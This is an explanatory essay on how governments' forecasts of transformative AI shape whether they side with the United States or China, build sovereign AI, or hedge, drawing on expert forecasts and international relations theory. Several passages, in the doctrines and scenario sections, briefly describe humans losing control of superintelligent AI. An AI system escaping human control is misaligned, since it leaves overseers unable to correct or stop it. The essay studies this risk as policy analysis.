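# How governments' expectations about transformative AI shape whom they side with and what they build

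## The choice governments face and the expectations behind it

The United States and China dominate the development of advanced artificial intelligence, so other governments have to decide whose systems to rely on, how far to rely on them, and what to build at home. Money, trade and old alliances influence those decisions, and expectations about AI may too. A state that thinks AI will transform military power within three years has more reason to hurry than one that expects slow, profitable improvements in office software.

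Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and military power on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often make this comparison. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast progress, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Because the term refers to AI's effects, AI could be transformative without matching people at everything.

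Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to match people at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ enough to move a forecast by years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding one, which requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. However, the Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its preferred name for AI in general, according to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The phrase in an American document is therefore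 weak evidence that its drafters expect machines beyond human ability.

### When, how much, and who can follow

Public debate tends to conflate three beliefs. A government's timeline belief is when it expects transformative AI to arrive. Its impact belief is how completely it expects AI to then change wealth and power. The most extreme impact would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals.

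The remaining belief is about catching up. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They treat this gap as separate from the speed of progress, though they grant that heavy spending on computing could increase both. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five narratives for testing policy, similarly treats the pace of capability and the concentration of access to models as separate uncertainties.

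A government can hold any mix of the three. A finance ministry might expect AGI by 2029 but think firms will absorb it through the market over decades, as they did electricity. This "soon but ordinary" view directs attention to prices and skills. Washington's public position on AI partly resembles it. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that the administration presents AI as an economic driver and not as a technology to constrain. A defence planner might hold the reverse view, "late but total", expecting AGI in the 2050s and thinking its owner will dominate everyone else. That planner would have no reason to rush for chips this year but plenty of reason to secure engineers, power stations and allies over a generation.

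The frontier premium, or how far the leading models are ahead of open ones, can overturn either conclusion. If transformative AI arrives soon, but a competent country can run a nearly equal open model a few months later, that country doesn't need a patron. If open models lag far behind, whoever owns the leading models can set terms.

### Where expert forecasts stand

Whether an expectation is early or late depends on what others expect. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI as defined above. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050,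 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance of no such agreement this century. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's forecast and that chance is included, the year by which agreement becomes as likely as not falls between 2050 and 2065.

The panel also estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity ranks at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, ten years before the same group's median date for AGI.

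The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, forecast on 10 November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By this the group means roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Its largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, a wide range for a dated forecast to rely on. It guessed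 that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. The group's simpler extrapolations, several of which do not use METR's estimate of the speed-up, still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts at virtually everything some two decades before LEAP's panel expects AGI, even though LEAP's AGI is a lower bar, so definitions do not explain the gap. Timing explains a little of it, since the panel answered six months before the METR-based update. Recent track records also lean towards the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts less so, and that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. LEAP's own survey provides an example. It asked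 for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and its medians lay between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes. None of this settles when AGI will come, because forecasters who underestimate the next year's progress can still be right about the next thirty years.

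A government planning for AGI before about 2030 therefore holds an early view, as do the AI Futures Project and many laboratory leaders. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that these leaders' confidence in continued scaling would put superintelligence within three to five years. A government planning for 2050 is in the middle of the LEAP panel's forecasts.

### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

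Computing capacity is the most unevenly distributed AI resource. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and attributes much of the shortfall to a scarcity of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

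The gap in models is smaller. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights, the files that let anyone run a model, by early November. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price of Opus, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*. This suggests that the frontier premium is small, at least among models on open sale. Anthropic reserves its strongest model, Mythos, for selected governments and institutions, so the premium that matters to a defence ministry may be larger.

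Each of the two powers has also gathered a coalition. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June, and in November India, the United States and eight other partners signed a further declaration that made protecting these supply chains a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

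In July 2026, China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, with the stated aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and it is outside the United Nations system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

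### The options

State alignment is a state's choice of which power to side with, and how closely. (This is unrelated to engineers' use of "alignment" to mean the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human aims.) In international relations, bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or more threatening power. Balancing means resisting such a power by building one's own strength or allying with others. Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on one outcome.

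The choice is hardest for middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Anton Leicht and Dean Ball argue that these countries have the most to gain and lose because they have industry and capable institutions but no control over whether or how others build the technology.

Siding with one power is the simplest course. It gives a government access to the best American chips and models, or to cheap and open Chinese ones, but that power may demand exclusivity. According to Fortune, the State Department has said that no country can be a trusted Pax Silica partner while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision.

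Other governments want to develop AI independently, which they often call "sovereign AI". This means building domestic models, chips or computing capacity to rely less on foreign suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how this went from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. Almost no country can become completely independent. Brookings points out that Japan's Noetra project, which develops Japanese models for robotics, remains exposed to American jurisdiction because it plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

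Governments can spread the cost of building frontier models by pooling their money. Leicht argued in an interview that a group of allied democracies could build its own for something like $500 billion over four years. But five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, so $500 billion would buy a place near the frontier at best. Governments that pool their money are also betting that frontier models will be worth much more than near-frontier ones, and the case for that bet weakens if near-frontier Chinese models cost next to nothing.

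A country can instead try to make itself indispensable. TSMC does this for Taiwan, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, does it for the Netherlands. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that finding the next such niche takes large investment and good intelligence about where frontier capabilities are heading. This option depends more on a government's forecasting than any of the others.

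Fast adoption is a less demanding option. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies, whoever builds it. This plan depends on foreign suppliers continuing to sell, which looked less certain after the US government cut foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The remaining option is hedging, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* lists much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada among the economies that have left their AI strategy open. Joining a group does not always settle a country's strategy. Japan was one of the first seven countries in Pax Silica, and a Japanese state agency selected Noetra for its work on domestic models. Most governments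 combine several of these approaches.

### Do expectations drive the choice?

Expectations about AI influenced a government's choice if it would have chosen differently had it expected AI to arrive at another time, to have larger or smaller effects, or to be easier or harder to copy. This is hard to tell in Kazakhstan's case. The country has minerals needed for AI hardware, cheap electricity for data centres, and an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion. It also received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. A government in that position would want good terms with both the United States and China whether it expected AGI in 2028 or not at all.

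It is difficult to find out what a government expects because people within it can disagree. A ministry of defence, a ministry of finance and a head of government may each expect transformative AI at a different time, and the resulting policy may match none of their timelines. Segal recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using the company's Claude model to support operations in Iran. France opposed joining Pax Silica before the EU signed.

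Public statements may also be a form of bargaining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that Beijing and Washington talk differently about their coalitions largely because Beijing still has to court third countries, while Washington already has a network of allies. Either government could send its message without holding any particular view of when AGI will come. A third country that wants offers from both sides also gains by sounding undecided.

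Strategy can also shape belief. A cabinet that has paid for a national model has a strong incentive to conclude that a model one year behind the frontier is good enough. Segal writes that middle powers "hope" the spread of AI through their economies will matter as much as invention, and such a hope is hard to distinguish from a forecast. A policy can even make the expectation behind it come true. Winter-Levy and colleagues include continued enforcement of American export controls on chips among the conditions under which the gap between American and Chinese systems would widen. Officials who backed the controls because they expected a large frontier premium could later cite that premium as proof that they were right. An expectation recorded before a budget or treaty is therefore far better evidence that belief shaped the decision than one first stated in the speech announcing it.

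## What international relations theory predicts

An expectation can only explain a choice if it favours one option over another. Consider two hypothetical cabinets governing the same middle power, a country with good engineers and a few factories that frontier AI depends on, but no frontier laboratory. The alarmed cabinet expects transformative AI within three years and thinks whoever owns it will be able to overpower everyone else. The calm cabinet expects decades of gradual gains in productivity. Scholars have argued for half a century about how states respond to rising power, and their theories imply at least three incompatible strategies for the alarmed cabinet.

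### Resisting the strongest, or the most dangerous

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them. Each state must therefore put its own survival first. Waltz expected states to balance against the strongest power, and wrote that secondary states with a free choice "flock to the weaker side". Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes this line in order to attack it.

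If states resist whoever is ahead, a government alarmed by the prospect of transformative AI has reason to build its own models, pool resources with other middle powers or lean towards China, since most new AI computing power has gone to the United States. A government that isn't alarmed has no new reason to act. But the American-led Pax Silica has grown quickly, which is odd if states do resist the leader.

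Waltz could reply that he was explaining why balances of power recur, not what each government does. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990), tried to explain governments' choices by their beliefs about military technology. When leaders think attackers have the advantage, as in 1914, they bind themselves tightly to allies because losing one would endanger them. When they think defenders have it, as in the 1930s, they leave the fighting to others. A government's view of whether AI favours attack could therefore matter as much as when it expects transformative AI to arrive. Analysts disagree about whether AI does favour attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite warnings about new biological weapons and about AI that could find hidden submarines, alongside arguments that countermeasures would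 defeat such efforts.

Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argued that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. A state is more threatening if it has greater total resources (aggregate power), is closer, has stronger offensive capabilities or seems to have more aggressive intentions. Unlike Waltz's account, this explained how the United States had gathered a coalition much stronger than the Soviet one. In his surveys of alliances in the Middle East and, later, Southwest Asia, Walt found balancing far more common than bandwagoning.

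In Walt's terms, a government that expects fast, total AI expects both the United States and China to gain aggregate power and offensive capability. It would judge which is the greater threat by their distance and perceived intentions, so alarmed governments in Tokyo and Brasília could agree on every forecast date and still choose different partners. A calm government would keep its existing alliances for the same reasons as before.

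Walt's theory is best known for predicting that states will resist a threatening power, but he allowed that they bandwagon, or side with that power, somewhat more often when they are weak, when they have no credible allies, or when a war is nearly decided. An extreme AI forecast can create all three conditions in a country that is now fairly strong, and the theory then predicts that it will bandwagon. If AI will be decisive in three years and a competitive national programme needs six, the country is weak for this purpose. If only two governments have frontier AI, the country has few potential allies, and if one of those governments already seems certain to win, the contest is nearly decided.

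### Joining the likely winner

Schweller objected that Walt had looked only at states under threat, which made bandwagoning look like surrender. Schweller argued that states also align to gain something, and compared how much a state would sacrifice to get what it wants with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. "Lions" are satisfied powers that will sacrifice a lot to defend their position. "Jackals" want more and follow a stronger aggressor for a share of the gains. "Lambs" will sacrifice little for either purpose, and often appease or follow whichever state seems to be rising.

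Schweller's cases include Bavaria and other middle-sized German states, which joined Napoleon and grew at the expense of smaller neighbours. After Germany's victories in May 1940, Japan abandoned neutrality and moved towards the Axis under the slogan "Don't miss the bus". Schweller also describes "wave of the future" bandwagoning, in which governments join a side because they expect it to prevail. He asserts that Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could, but names none of them. His cases show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but not how often, because he picked them to illustrate the point.

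A government that is alarmed about transformative AI and wants more wealth or status should join the expected winner early, while the winner still has reason to reward its support. A calm government might join the same coalition for investment, but would have no reason to hurry or to turn down the other side's offers. Membership of Pax Silica or WAICO alone is therefore weak evidence of what a government expects from AI, and a commitment that is early, exclusive and expensive is stronger evidence.

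Later work adds conditions unrelated to forecasts. According to a review on E-International Relations, *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, Motin's theory is that states bandwagon with a potential regional hegemon because of its offensive capabilities, an existing conflict with a third rival and the support of other great powers. Niou and Zeigler built a formal model of enemies who ally against a common threat and found no uniform preference for balancing or bandwagoning, though bandwagoning with friends was generally better. To attribute a state's choice to AI forecasts, an analyst first has to rule out these older explanations.

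A state that backs the expected winner can guess wrong. Italy joined Germany in 1940 and ended up on the losing side after the United States entered the war. Even if the state guesses correctly, the winner may later turn on it, as Napoleon and Hitler both did to states that had sided with them.

### Keeping options open

Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise, treats hedging as a strategy in its own right. A hedging state pursues several policies whose effects offset one another, because the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain. It trades with the rising power, draws it into shared institutions and defers to it on some matters, while working with other states to stop it from dominating. Kuik thought a state could hedge only when it faces no immediate threat, ideology does not divide the region, and the great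 powers are not in an all-out rivalry that forces smaller states to choose sides.

The calm cabinet can hedge for years under those conditions. Whether the alarmed cabinet hedges depends on whether it is confident about the winner as well as the date. If it is, it gains little from keeping a second supplier. If it is confident only about the date and cannot tell whether Washington or Beijing will win, it has even more reason to avoid backing the wrong one, until one of them forces it to choose. Knowing only when a government expects AGI therefore does little to help predict whether it will hedge.

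Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies similar reasoning to South Korea, Singapore and India. Governments do not know which technical ecosystem will prevail, whose rules will become global norms or which partner will keep supplying chips. Committing early could lock them into the wrong technology, so delay has value. Tran adds that because the great powers cannot verify each other's AI, capable middle powers can profit by offering trusted audits and certification. That role suits a slow transition better than a three-year race, because institutions need time to earn trust.

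The claim that a country is hedging is hard to refute because almost any mixture of policies fits the label. A useful test is whether the country keeps its commitments to both sides small and reversible. A country that sends delegates to both coalitions but builds all its data centres around one side's chips has largely chosen that side.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The theories so far are about whom states side with, but James Fearon and Robert Powell asked why states that understand each other perfectly might still fail to agree.

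Suppose two states whose relative power is stable are dividing a territory worth 1. The dissatisfied state would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the dissatisfied state will accept a share of *p*(1 − *d*), since this is what it could expect from war. Its opponent always prefers conceding that share to fighting, because it keeps the value *d* that war would have destroyed. Neither state therefore has a reason to fight if both know the odds.

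A shift in power can remove this solution. Suppose the states must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. The winner of a war today would take both, but fighting would destroy 10% of each. One state leads in AI. Its rival would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once the leader's AI matures. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 per period to the rival, or 1.26 in total.

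The leader could promise the rival 0.63 in each period. The leader would then keep 0.74 in total, compared with 0.54 if they fought, so it would gain from the deal and the rival would lose nothing. But tomorrow fighting will be worth only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the rival, and the leader will have no reason to give it more than that. The rival anticipates this. Even if the leader gave up everything today, the rival could count on only 1 + 0.18 = 1.18, less than the 1.26 it expects from war, so it attacks.

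The leading state's president may fully intend to share, but no court can hold the state to that promise after its incentives change, and a successor may feel no obligation to keep it. The severity of this commitment problem depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. If the leader's AI reduced the rival's chances only from 70% to 50%, surrendering everything today would give the rival 1.45 in total, so some smaller concession would keep the peace. Slow, ordinary AI progress therefore leaves room for bargains that governments can renew as power changes, but a fast, total shift may leave no such room.

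Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates a related problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most prefer to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. For states, peace becomes unenforceable when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state would win 70% of the time by attacking and 40% by defending, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the disputed prize. The state would need at least 60% of the prize to stay peaceful, but its opponent would concede at most 50%. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two main explanations, hidden information and commitment problems, to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment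 problems.

A middle power cannot plausibly attack Washington or Beijing, but it has the same problem with its patron. The patron may need its minerals, chipmaking machines or military bases today, but may stop needing them once it has decisive AI. The middle power would then be relying on goodwill for any promised share of the benefits in 2030, a bet that scenario modellers have called the "Vassal's Wager". An alarmed cabinet should therefore demand its share in advance, in forms that are hard to take back, such as model weights, computing capacity on its own soil or a say over what the patron trains. None of these is fully secure. Weights go out of date, and the patron might be able to disable chips remotely.

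The cabinet should also be careful about what it gives up in return for access to AI models. Powell covers bargains over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis. Control over a supply-chain bottleneck also affects future bargaining power, because a country that trades it for access to this year's models will have less to offer when it needs the next ones.

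Fearon doubts that AI will shift power this far between nuclear-armed states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even if it has no AGI. A disarming first strike would need thousands of untested parts to work together on the first attempt, and the defender could disperse its weapons, use decoys or smuggle bombs into enemy cities. If he is right, France and India have less reason to worry than Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons. An alarmed government might then prefer building nuclear weapons to building a national language model.

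That argument is about AI's actual capabilities, but leaders act on what they believe about them. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. But greater certainty helps only if states can accept what they learn. In Powell's historical example, Britain tried to satisfy Hitler while it was uncertain of his aims, and became readier to fight as it grew more certain of them.

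This complicates the claim that diverging expectations prevent agreement. Disagreement about who would win can cause wars. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost sure of victory, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Their estimates added up to more than 100%, and Russia saw little reason to compromise. But while agreeing on a calm forecast makes bargaining easier, agreeing on an alarming one may not. If every government came to agree that AI would soon let one of them dominate the others, they would be in the same position as the two sides in the worked example above, who know the odds and still cannot make a deal.

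### How far ahead leaders look

Fearon and Powell assume that leaders weigh the future consistently. Other scholars ask which futures leaders notice, and how much they discount them.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the most dangerous state is often a dominant one that expects deep and inevitable decline, because it would rather fight while it is still strong. For AI, this applies mainly to whichever of the two great powers expects to fall behind. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which is more useful for middle powers, argues that trade encourages peace when a dependent state expects it to continue, and conflict when the state expects to be cut off, as Japan was from American oil in 1941. For a government that depends on foreign AI models, the theory implies that it will be content to buy them while supply looks safe. If it expects to lose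 access, it should stockpile chips, build substitutes or use its own exports to apply pressure. It could do all this without changing its forecast of when AGI will arrive.

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein explains why states often cooperate with a rising power that may later threaten them. The benefits of cooperation come now, while the danger is distant and uncertain, so leaders postpone dealing with it. His theory suggests how a "late but total" planner, a government that expects AI to be decisive but not until the 2050s, will behave. It will buy cheap models from a possible adversary and leave the problem to its successors, even though its expectations give it reason to spend decades preparing. When timelines shorten, the government can no longer put off the problem, and its policy should harden even if the supplier's behaviour has not changed.

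Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport's *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012) draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. As a goal gets closer, they think less about whether it is desirable and more about whether it is feasible. Governments that expect transformative AI to be far off should therefore find it easy to sign broad declarations about humanity's future with AI, while those that expect it soon should argue about inspections and costs.

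*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) uses the same psychology to distinguish commercial AI from AI built for the state. Engineers and customers work directly with commercial systems and solve specific problems together. Security officials reason from afar about an adversary's future systems, so they rely on ideology where they lack details. Max expects technical cooperation to continue alongside strategic rivalry, with little trust carrying over between the two. The argument is an untested classification, but it suggests why a country's trade officials and generals might choose different partners.

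Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) shows how leaders interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe, and how readily they mistake another state's defensive measures for hostile ones. Both errors are easy to make about AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it can't be counted like planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two cabinets could therefore read the same test results and each become more confident in opposite forecasts. On Jervis's account, a government's beliefs about AI may explain its choice well even when they are inaccurate.

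### Firms and supply chains

These theories grew out of a history of armies and territory, which AI fits awkwardly. A standard index of national power, described by Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. It would barely reflect American dominance in AI computing, except through the electricity that data centres use. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose other ingredients: AI chips, electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers. Their model is a diagram of how these might interact, and its growth curves are notional rather than simulated, but it shows how a country with plenty of chips can still lack the electricity or water to run them.

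Private ownership is a harder problem because Waltz and Walt wrote about governments that commanded the forces they threatened or promised to use. A middle power that relies on an American model depends on both the company that made it and the government that regulates that company, and the two may disagree, as they did when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treat companies as strategic actors. They propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and argue that firms would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of lucrative markets.

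Supply chains can also make a state depend on the power it is trying to resist. Tran notes that Cold War states could shelter within fairly separate blocs, whereas today even adversaries are connected through trade, finance and technical standards. A country that builds a "sovereign" model on Nvidia chips is balancing against the United States with chips that the US government allows it to buy. Clancy and Naugle's comparison with air forces suggests that this dependence is less new than it seems, since a country that buys foreign fighter jets also depends on a foreign supplier and can lose the use of borrowed airfields.

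Much of the older theory still applies if offensive capability includes the power to cut off access to AI, and if closeness includes a country's position in the supply chain as well as its location. Walt's finding that foreign aid alone rarely determines whom states side with may not hold, however. A Cold War government that lost Soviet weapons could often turn to American ones, but a government that loses Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives because Huawei produces much less computing power. Access to AI could therefore win more loyalty than aid did, for as long as substitutes remain scarce.

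### One belief, three strategies

An alarmed government can use the same forecast to justify bandwagoning because there is no time to build its own AI, balancing because the threat is grave, or obstructing the leader because each year of delay preserves the government's own bargaining power. Its choice depends on its other beliefs about whether a national or joint programme could finish in time, whether one great power is clearly less dangerous than the other, and whether the country controls anything that could slow the leader down.

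The argument that states will balance against a leading AI power is strongest if frontier models have only a small advantage over open ones, because an alarmed government could then build on open models. Britain similarly built its own atomic bomb with knowledge from its wartime work with the Americans.

Governments may also have a motive for obstruction that the classic theories don't include. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humans losing control of superintelligent systems. A government that believes this has reason to slow down even an ally that is leading the race, because the ally's victory would not protect it. It might refuse to export chipmaking equipment to either side, or make access to its minerals conditional on limits to AI training. A Dutch or Japanese government could consider such measures, but most governments could do little more than campaign for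 a treaty.

The theories differ in the behaviour they predict and in the evidence that would support them.

| Theory | If AI is fast and total | If AI is slow and ordinary | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing against power | Build at home or join the weaker side | No new response to AI | States move away from the leader as its lead grows |
| Balance of threat | Ally against the most menacing power, or give in if weak and isolated | Existing threats still decide alliances | States with the same forecast but different neighbours choose different partners |
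| Bandwagoning for profit | Join the expected winner early | Take good offers from either side | Unthreatened states join without coercion, and switch when the lead changes |
| Hedging | Hedge until the winner is clear or a great power forces a choice | Keep ties with both | Commitments to both sides stay small and reversible |
| Commitment problems | Obstruct the leader, or demand payment in advance | Accept promises and renegotiate | States reject generous future shares but accept control over assets now |
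| Trade expectations | Stockpile and build if a cut-off seems likely | Buy abroad while supply looks safe | Policy changes after a supply scare, with no change in timelines |
| Time horizons | Confront possible threats now | Cooperate and postpone | Policy hardens when forecasts shorten, with no change in the rival's conduct |

Several rows can fit the same event. A national computing programme could be balancing, insurance against a cut-off or an attempt to win better terms from a patron. How the government runs the programme helps to distinguish these motives. A government that is balancing will pay extra to remove the leading state's components, while one that fears a cut-off will accept any supplier it trusts. A government that wants better terms will scale the programme back once it gets them.

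The book *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, on responses to China's rise, treats the value of delay as one influence on how states react to a possible threat. Delay is most valuable to a country that is catching up and least valuable to one that is falling behind, so two equally alarmed governments may disagree about whether to slow AI down. The cleanest test of whether forecasts drive strategy would be a government that sharply revises its forecast while its neighbours, suppliers and allies stay the same. If its strategy also stays the same, the forecast was probably not driving it.

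## Scenario models that tie strategy to expectations

It is hard to isolate how expectations about AI affect real governments' strategies, because their neighbours, suppliers and allies rarely stay the same for long. In a scenario model, analysts can change an assumption about AI, hold the rest fixed and work out which strategy then makes sense. Several have done this since 2025, and they disagree about which assumption matters most.

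### Three doctrines about where AI is heading

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of AI researchers, executives and commentators into three groups.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first state or company to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. It expects AI to become able to do most AI research, so that whoever has the best system also improves fastest and even a small lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. With these it can force every rival AI programme to stop, while suffering little harm itself. The argument fails if any step fails. For example, if AI speeds up research but missile interceptors still take a decade to build and test, rivals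 have time to respond.

People who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of this but expect humans to lose control of the superintelligence, so that nobody wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, while separate states and the basic structure of the economy survive. Its adherents usually expect slower progress, but Amadori and colleagues also place in this group essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both expect dramatic progress within a few years.

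Each doctrine implies a different foreign policy. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine wants its own side to win the AI race. One that accepts the extinction doctrine wants nobody to finish the race, including its allies. One that accepts the replacement doctrine wants to stay competitive in AI, as it would in any important industry, and sees no need for controls on the scale of nuclear non-proliferation.

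The dominance and extinction camps both think superintelligence could come soon, and both expect it to be immensely powerful, but they disagree about whether its makers can control it. A government's view on control can therefore reverse its strategy even if its timeline, impact belief and view of the frontier premium stay the same.

The categories describe experts, many of whom fit more than one, and a cabinet of twenty ministers is even less likely to fit just one. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to stay ahead of China, in line with the dominance doctrine, but has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse of AI, at 10–25%.

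### The Vassal's Wager

A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), turns these beliefs into predictions about states. It focuses on a future in which AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research and no international agreement prevents dangerous systems. Each state's strategic position then depends on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The paper predicts a race between the superpowers with three possible endings: one superpower dominates the world, someone loses control of the AI, or the trailing side attacks while it still can.

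The losing side attacks if progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide its programme, because otherwise it can't know that its last chance has come. The paper's conclusion conflicts with Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more transparent race could be more stable.

Middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the paper expects the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but its rivals might not believe the threat, because it would struggle to define precisely which AI development is forbidden and has no small nuclear response to a small violation.

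The remaining strategy is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron develops transformative AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and respects its ally's sovereignty once it no longer has to. As an illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed 41% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed 66% of the time.

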